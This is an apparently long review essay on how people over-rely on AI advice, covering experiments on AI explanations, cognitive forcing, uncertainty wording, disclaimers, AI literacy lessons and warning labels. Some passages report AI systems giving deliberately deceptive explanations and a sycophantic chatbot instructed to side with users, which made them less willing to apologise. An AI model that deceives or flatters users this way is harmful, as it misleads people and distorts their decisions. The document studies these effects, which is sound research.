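In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 1,192 people made 23,840 judgments about true and false statements. An AI labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, with or without an explanation. Wrong labels persuaded people more when they came with a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

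The second result may partly reflect what people believed beforehand. Someone who already believes a true headline can become only slightly more confident when an honest AI confirms it, but can become much less confident when a deceptive AI argues against it. Deception could therefore change more minds even if people found both kinds of explanation equally convincing. The comparison between wrong labels with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the explanations themselves did harm.

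The version published in 2025, with 589 people and 11,780 judgments of news headlines, also reports a more hopeful result. People found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons given did not logically support the conclusion, so they evidently could notice a bad argument. A valid argument from false premises is harder to reject, because they have to know, or look up, that the premises are false.

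### Medical students with a persuasive adviser

An explanation can mislead without any intent to deceive. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 Chinese medical students diagnose 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right about 73 percent of the time. Half the students also saw clinical reasons for the advice, such as the symptoms that pointed to a diagnosis.

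Giving reasons for the advice raised the average number of points students gave the correct diagnosis from 87.4 to 93.7 when the advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 when the advice was wrong. Other parts of the draft give slightly different figures. Because the advice was usually right, the reasons helped overall, by a little over three points.

Some students saw a single diagnosis from the AI, and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students who saw probabilities put 18.2 points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4 for those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding reasons lowered these figures to 11.6 and 7.3, respectively. Reasons therefore reduced the benefit of showing the AI's uncertainty by nearly half, from 7.8 points to 4.3.

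According to the paper's abstract, misleading explanations harm uncertain decision-makers most, but the tables don't clearly show this. When the AI was wrong, explanations led to a loss of 3.7 points among the least confident quarter of students, 7.8 among the fairly confident third quarter, and 3.0 among the most confident quarter. The introduction reports a 14.4-point loss for uncertain students, but the results section reports that figure for students whose first diagnosis had been correct.

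Skill seems to matter more than confidence. The best diagnosticians lost 10.0 points and the weakest lost 2.6, while students who were good but unsure of themselves lost 12.4. One reason is that the weakest students had less room to drop, since they gave the correct diagnosis only 9.2 points to begin with. The pattern is tentative, because the researchers' statistical model showed no significant difference by skill in the harm from wrong advice.

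### Explaining only when the AI is confident

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They simulated a threshold of 85 percent, assuming it would cover 45 percent of cases, with the AI right in 91 percent of those. They estimate that this rule would improve accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining every answer.

It is hard to see where the extra benefit comes from. In the model behind these estimates, an explanation adds 6.0 points when the AI is right and takes away 4.4 when it is wrong. If those effects are the same at every level of confidence, the rule would produce

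0.45 × (0.91 × 6.0 − 0.09 × 4.4) ≈ 2.3 points

which is worse than explaining everything. The rule prevents some harm, but it also withholds explanations from a large number of cases in which the AI is right. On these figures an explanation is worth showing whenever p × 6.0 is greater than (1 − p) × 4.4, where p is the chance that the AI is right. That works out at anything above 42 percent. In the cases that the rule leaves unexplained, the AI would still be right about 58 percent of the time.

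The proposal could work if explanations help much more when the AI is confident, but no student in the experiment worked under such a rule. It might also make sense for an AI that is wrong more often than right when it is unsure. For the AI in this experiment, the results suggest that it is better to explain nearly everything, even though the explanations did not help students recognise bad advice.

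### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

If a chatbot's explanation contains facts that the user can check, it may not matter whether those facts produced the answer. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. If a proof-checking program accepts the proof, it is correct, regardless of how the model found it or says it found it. People who noticed that 213 million is not two thirds of 430 million also didn't need to know how the chatbot had arrived at "yes". Young cites a related argument from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a reasoning trace can be informative even when it is unfaithful.

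This is right as far as the answer is concerned. For someone who only wants to know how many people live in Brazil, the explanation's faithfulness matters little, and a link to a source will help her more than a perfect record of how the model produced the answer.

Checking the facts in an explanation doesn't answer questions about the AI itself. A loan applicant can confirm that she missed two payments, but she can't learn from this whether the bank's system used her postcode. Checking might even increase overtrust, because an explanation looks more trustworthy when all its facts turn out to be correct.

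The same problem arises when someone uses a chatbot for a second opinion. Suppose a woman tells it she thinks her new glasses are causing her headaches. The chatbot agrees, mainly because she said so, and adds that new lenses can cause headaches and that the timing fits. She checks both points and finds they are correct. She now believes that she and the chatbot reached the same conclusion independently, but it might have agreed just as readily if she had blamed her pillow. She could not have learned this from the facts in the explanation. She could find out by opening a new chat and describing the headaches without her theory, which is more or less the researchers' hint test in reverse.

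## Explanations redesigned to make users check

Few people would think of opening a second chat to test an answer from the first. Even those who know to do this may not bother when the answer looks fine. Several groups of researchers have therefore changed how advice appears, so that users have to think before they can accept it. But a display that makes advice slower or less pleasant to use may put people off good advice as well as bad.

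### Deciding before the advice appears

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgment so that the person has to think it through. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead judge every answer by their general impression of how good the AI is.

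The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the photographs, it missed the main source of carbohydrates. It might, for example, overlook the rice on a plate of curry.

The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people chose for themselves first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button. The researchers hoped that people would form their own idea and then compare the AI's reasons with it.

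When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 percent of the time with ordinary explanations and 48 percent with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with ordinary explanations and 27 percent with forcing. People without AI found it 49 percent of the time in the same photographs, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost with ordinary explanations.

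Across all the photographs, forcing made almost no difference (57 percent right, against 56 percent). If it helped that much when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72 percent of those cases with ordinary explanations and 67 percent with forcing. On these rough figures, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. That suggests forcing made people somewhat better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but chance could explain a difference of this size.

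Buçinca and colleagues also report that people least liked the designs that helped most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but ratings of trust, liking and difficulty did not differ significantly. The main evidence is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system did worse when it was wrong. This may be because annoying designs work better, or because people who catch an AI's mistakes like it less.

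The more obvious drawback of the waiting design is that someone with 100 cases a day would spend 50 minutes looking at the message. The message was also untrue, which conflicts with the aim of giving people a more accurate view of the AI.

Forcing designs don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. Researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. With repeated use, people may stop thinking during a 30-second wait and look at their phones instead.

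### Leaving part of the work to the user

A partial explanation gives some of the reasoning, so the user has to engage with the problem to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

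Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, which predicts that partial explanations should work better because they require more thinking. The result fits better with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier, because a complete path is probably quicker to check than one with a piece missing.

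In *AI Help Me Think but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that built on the user's own reasons for a decision. The second led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with people's own thinking, but the first took less effort to use and offered more ideas that people hadn't thought of.

### Arguments for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still explains only the machine's own decision, so a person who waits 30 seconds then gets a one-sided case. It proposes "evaluative AI", which presents the evidence for and against each option and recommends none of them. A doctor would see the evidence for and against pneumonia, then for and against heart failure, and would have to weigh the two diagnoses herself.

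Experiments have more often tested a weaker version, in which the AI still gives an answer but adds reasons against it. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read reasons for and against an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read the plain reasoning trace, but they were less inclined to accept answers.

*Criticality*, a tool for complex decisions, finds evidence for each claim and sorts it into supporting, neutral and contradictory. In a test with 13 people, participants justified their decisions better with *Criticality* than with ChatGPT 5 Pro. However, the test was very small, and a well-justified decision can still be wrong.

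### Saying "I'm not sure"

A much simpler change is to word the AI's answers to express uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Three of the four groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, half of which were wrong, and could follow the links or search the web. For one group, half the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but".

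An expression of doubt in the AI's answer should prompt people to check elsewhere before accepting it. With first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with the AI 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent without any. They also got more questions right (72.8 percent, against 63.9). Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers added the doubts at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, people accepted 92.2 percent of right answers without the phrase and 89.2 percent with it. For wrong answers, the figures were 56.4 and 48.0 percent. d′ was about 1.3 with or without the phrase, so the phrase made people more reluctant to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

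But even when a wrong answer came without the phrase, people in that group accepted it less often than people who never saw the AI express doubt (56.4 percent, against 67.0). These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a few admissions of doubt reminded people that the AI could be wrong and led them to check more of its answers.

An AI that expressed doubt mostly about its wrong answers could presumably do better. Consistent with this, readers in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. But Kim and colleagues note that language models' own expressions of doubt often match their errors poorly.

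The main drawback was that first-person doubts made people less willing to use the system, which might matter to a company. Their average rating for willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with the doubts and 3.25 without. The doubts hardly changed ratings of how human the system seemed (3.00 with them, 3.07 without), although a phrase like "I'm not sure" could make software seem more like a person. People with no AI got 74.2 percent of answers right and took less time, as might be expected when half the AI's answers were wrong.

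### When less overreliance is just less reliance

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) makes the main objection to all these redesigns, which is that they reduce overreliance by making people rely less on all AI advice, including good advice. In its experiment, 400 people answered two difficult law school admission test questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again.

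One group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that left out the answer, or a calculation that left out the last step.

For the law questions, the table shows how often people switched to advice that differed from their first answer, and the d′ and c calculated from those rates.

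| What people saw | Right advice followed (H) | Wrong advice followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

The results for highlighting fit the objection well. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often, and d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, barely changed. Leaving out the answer did somewhat better, because it reduced the use of right advice less than the use of wrong advice. Only the disclaimer made people less likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice.

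Bo and colleagues judge success by the ratio of H to F, and only the disclaimer raised it significantly (p = .04). This was one of twelve comparisons, and the result would not remain significant after correction for all twelve. The d′ values have a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, and final accuracy on the law questions did not differ significantly between the groups. The disclaimer therefore only narrowly avoids the objection, and on only one task.

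The ratio is also a lenient test, because it rises when people become more cautious. In the earlier example of an alarming warning, the user's ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.1, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two of the three redesigns did not significantly improve even this ratio, which strengthens the objection, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

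The jar experiment is the clearest evidence against leaving out the answer. Good advice meant an estimate closer to the truth than the person's own. With ordinary advice, people moved at least slightly towards good advice 91 percent of the time and towards bad advice 85 percent of the time. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, those figures fell to 67 and 57 percent. People were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.3. If only moves of more than halfway towards the advice are counted, people who had to finish the calculation followed good and bad advice equally often, at 45 percent. Many of them evidently didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

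Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given ordinary advice. The disclaimer added almost no time. Highlighting made the advice take longer to read and lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was and how confident it had made them.

This comparison may be a little unfair to cognitive forcing, because everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the forcing designs from the meal experiment. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results show what each redesign adds for people who have already thought about the question, and people who go straight to the chatbot might react differently.

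### Adapting to the user's trust

A redesign that mainly pushes people towards rejecting advice might still help those who accept too much of it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

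These trust ratings predicted the doctors' mistakes. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers then changed the display based on the trust rating. When trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer, which cut inappropriate reliance in those cases by 9 to 38 percent. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, which cut inappropriate reliance in those cases by 19 to 36 percent. The often-quoted "up to 38 percent" is the best result from several experiments, and it covers only low-trust cases in which the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

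Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and constantly showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse. A forced 10-second pause also helped when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, so people who doubt the AI seem to need reasons and not just a delay.

With a real language model, adapting the display raised accuracy from 58.4 to 67.8 percent when trust was low or high. People with low trust rejected good advice less often (44.4 percent, down from 65.1), and people with high trust accepted bad advice less often (42.4 percent, down from 56.4).

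This answers the objection in practice, because the display no longer pushes everyone the same way. But it doesn't show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of right advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted, and this total also falls when someone with an extreme leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice moves towards the middle. For a user with a d′ of 1, moving c from −1 to 0 cuts the total by nearly a fifth, from 76 to 62 percent. Her decisions may be better as a result, even though her ability to tell right advice from wrong hasn't changed.

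Using this method outside an experiment is harder because the system has to know how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions with the AI, but their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only about 0.5. Ordinary users also rarely learn the correct answer after each decision. And a company could use the method to raise low trust but not to lower high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

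### Putting the evidence next to the answer

The redesigns so far mostly change the advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, instead made the advice easier to check. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read no explanation. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

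Nearly all participants looked at the evidence. About 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. By contrast, most participants in the experiment with the invented assistant Theta never opened a link. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made checking feel like less work, although the instructions and the task also differed between the two experiments.

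| What people saw besides the evidence | Right verdicts used (H) | Wrong verdicts used (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues attribute much of this ability to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would have done without it. Participants also had an easier choice than most participants in similar studies, since they could ask for more research without saying that the AI was wrong.

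Without an explanation, 83 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 57 percent of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55 percent of those given an explanation of the uncertainty. The groups judged the verdicts about equally well, so the explanations may have saved people some reading without making their judgments much worse.

Explanations of the AI's uncertainty were meant to reduce overreliance, but some participants understandably found them confusing. One explanation concerned the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A headline in the evidence denied that a professor had said this. The explanation counted the denial as a reason to think the claim false, but counted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same headline, as a reason to think it true. The explanation may describe a muddled model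 accurately, but it doesn't help a reader much.

In early trials, people only had to say whether a claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to consider the AI's answer. Reading two documents and ignoring the AI seems sensible for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but it takes time, and most people use an AI to save time.

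*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, concludes that no single form of explanation suits every task. It also distinguishes how useful an explanation is to the reader from how faithful it is and how convincing it sounds, and the windmill explanation shows why that distinction is needed.

### People who enjoy thinking

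*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes research finding that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. Some people mind effort less than others, so a redesign that demands it might mainly help those who enjoy it. To check this, Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants into two groups, those with a high need for cognition and those with a low one.

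When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy thinking, and from 3 to 6 percent among the others. The difference between these increases could easily be chance, although only the first was statistically significant and the researchers concluded that forcing is more beneficial for people who enjoy thinking. On the simpler step of finding the right ingredient, both groups improved significantly, by 21 and 17 points respectively.

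Other studies had broadly similar results. In the psychiatric experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, cognitive forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations.

In the hard mazes, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the trait mattered, possibly because a highlighted path reduces the work of checking, while cognitive forcing adds to it. This can't be the only reason, because the path and grammar studies also included full explanations, which should have saved people work too.

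If the difference is real, forcing would widen an existing gap. With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking found the right ingredient in 66 percent of all the photographs, while the others found it in 45 percent.

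## Warnings and lessons about AI and their effect on reliance

The explanations and redesigns discussed so far accompany a particular answer. A company or school can instead tell people once, in general terms, how an AI system works and where it goes wrong. This costs little and doesn't take up users' time when they get an answer. But an early study of this kind of explanation found that it could make people trust a bad system more.

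*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

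An unexplained mistake could mean that anything is wrong with the aid, while a mistake with a known cause looks like an exception, even though knowing the cause doesn't show how often the aid errs. The explanation therefore corrected a misjudgment among students with a reliable aid, but it gave students with an unreliable one an excuse for errors they should have counted against it. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users made similar excuses for the program.

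### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The most familiar warning about AI is probably the line that accompanies ChatGPT's answers. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis, after which they could change their answer. One group, chosen at random, also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

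Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, so if the true rate without the warning is 15.3 percent, the true rate with it could be roughly 8 to 32 percent.

The paper's title says the warnings "fail", but it is unclear what would have counted as success. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers on average in earlier research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. If so, we can learn little from their result about people who believe nearly everything a chatbot tells them.

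A disclaimer worked better in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, at least on law school admission questions. A reader who heeds a reminder to verify can rework such a question, but a medical student has nothing further to check when a case fits two diagnoses equally well.

Urging people to be suspicious may even do harm. Peters and Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a notice from their research group, TRR 318.

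### A four-minute lesson

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text that, unlike a one-line warning, was long enough to explain how a chatbot works. It explained that ChatGPT repeatedly predicts the next word, using the example of filling the gap in "The dog is ___". It also showed screenshots of invented facts and failed logic problems, warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and gave tips such as checking facts elsewhere. Students took about four minutes to read it. A control group read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for.

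The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles meant for 13- and 14-year-olds, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use each solution. Half the solutions were wrong. One wrong solution gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion. The table shows how often each group accepted ChatGPT's solutions, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

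| What students read | Right solutions accepted (H) | Wrong solutions accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Introduction and lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Puppart and Aru conclude that the lesson did not reduce overreliance but did make students ignore more of ChatGPT's correct solutions. The increase in ignored correct solutions was statistically significant (p = .025). The conclusion about overreliance is much less certain because the groups had only 19 and 17 students. Overreliance was 7 percentage points lower with the lesson, with a 95 percent interval, calculated from the published averages, from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

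They also doubt that the lesson made students generally wary, because wary students should have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. But these students did accept slightly fewer, and general wariness seems the simplest explanation for the results in the table. The lesson moved c by 0.36 towards rejection, slightly more than chance would easily produce if we treat all judgments as independent. The drop in d′ is the same size but has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so we can't tell whether the lesson made students worse at spotting errors.

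Such wariness makes people's judgments less accurate when an AI is usually right. If only one solution in ten were wrong and students behaved the same way, they would judge about 77 percent of solutions correctly without the lesson and 62 percent with it.

The lesson's content may explain why it didn't help more. It taught students that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable, which gave them a reason to doubt every answer but no way to identify the wrong ones. Students looking at a screenshot also couldn't follow two of its tips, to ask the same question several times and to ask for the reasoning, unless they opened ChatGPT themselves. Students who received the lesson spent no longer deciding on each puzzle than the control group (1.56 minutes, against 1.64).

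Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that quick thinking leads to overreliance. But students who took longer over right solutions also accepted fewer of those, so perhaps the slower students preferred to solve the puzzles themselves.

Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a 2026 paper, reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. So the Estonian result is a reason to test lessons before using them in schools, but it doesn't show that short lessons can't work.

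### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a medical publication.

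Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where they received the same advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

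Every physician in this trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. The result shows only that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

The comparison probably also overstates how much harm the errors did. Physicians in the error-free group had a correct answer available in every case. Those in the other group who spotted an error and ignored the advice still had to make the diagnosis unaided, and might well have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group without any AI would have helped separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of not having correct advice.

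### Surveys of people who know more about AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI. This fits Weizenbaum's idea that a program stops seeming magical once people understand it.

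Puppart and Aru cite a similar result from medicine. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation as those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it.

But knowledge of AI also seems to go with overconfidence. In research by Fernandes and colleagues (2025), people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

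These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Someone who understands language models may be less eager to use one but very confident of doing well with it when she does. Being receptive to AI also isn't necessarily an error, since someone keen to use a reliable system may be judging it better than someone who avoids it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nobody has yet studied receptivity and reliance together.

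These correlations don't show what would happen if we taught people more about AI. People who dislike AI may read more about its faults, in which case their attitude would explain their knowledge. Clinicians who know machine learning may also differ from their colleagues in age or in the hospitals where they work. And if researchers measure literacy by asking people how much they know, confident people will tend to rate both their knowledge and their performance highly.

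The surveys can still help a school or hospital decide who needs attention, since a group can be at risk whatever the cause. They can also be evidence against the claim that knowing a lot about AI guarantees good judgment, if they show that people who know a lot still misjudge how well they do with it.

### Telling people that the chatbot flatters them

A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead users about their own behaviour by taking their side in a quarrel, and they may then see less reason to apologise. The Decoder reports on a study in Science, led by Myra Cheng, in which a single conversation with such a chatbot reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28 percent. Telling participants that the response came from an AI made no difference.

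Legislators have nevertheless considered requiring labels on chatbots, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such labels. Each of the 2,610 participants had been in a dispute where it was unclear who was right, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, which replied eight times. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and to suggest an action such as apologising only if the user asked about it.

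A quarter of the people recruited saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A notice that the chatbot is AI and may take the user's side even if the user is in the wrong.
- The second banner, plus a sentence stating that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table compares each banner with no banner using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Cohen's d is unrelated to d′.

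| What participants rated | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy | Sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Having been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
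| Wish to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain notice changed nothing that the researchers measured. The two banners about sycophancy slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. For the largest effect in the table, a randomly chosen person who saw the banner would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55 percent of the time. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or on their wish to make amends.

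The paper's title goes a little further than this. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on these last two ratings only if the 95 percent interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The intervals for the two sycophancy banners allow improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in the rating for feeling in the right, so that result is inconclusive by the researchers' test. For the wish to make amends, the plain notice and the banner about harms pass the test, and the middle banner narrowly fails it.

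It is also uncertain whether the banners changed trust more than they changed how right people felt. The middle banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 (p = .049) and feelings of being in the right by 0.08 (p = .15). Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The results for making amends are better evidence that the banners changed what people thought of the chatbot more than how it affected them, because the banner about harms had practically no effect there.

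We also don't know who was at fault in these disputes. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for, and a warning that made everyone feel guiltier would have misled them. As with right and wrong answers, a good warning would lower confidence only among people who were in the wrong, and this experiment could not have detected whether the warning did that.

### Why people may distrust an adviser and still follow it

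Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she treated her sister badly. She asks a friend who would take her side 90 percent of the time if she had behaved well and 40 percent of the time if she hadn't. If the friend takes her side, the chance that she behaved well rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. A chatbot that takes everyone's side gives her no information, so her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

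The banners said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people when they are wrong, not that it would side with everyone. A participant could accept this and still think the chatbot agreed with her because she was right. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, and that a general warning does little to change this.

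They also suggest that flattery works through feelings. The banners did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them, and earlier research found that flattery can influence people even when they recognise it as insincere. On this account, the warning changes what people think of the chatbot on reflection, but hearing "you did nothing wrong" comforts them as much as before.

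Feelings can't fully explain this pattern, because it also appears with false information about the world, which doesn't usually flatter its reader. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), discussed in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

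A simpler possibility is that people may trust the chatbot less after a warning but still accept its reasons. If the chatbot points out that the woman's sister had cancelled on her twice, that is still true after she reads that the chatbot flatters people. The warning doesn't give her the other side of the story, such as why her sister cancelled. This would be a reason to change the chatbot instead, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose that it offer several perspectives or ask questions before it takes sides.

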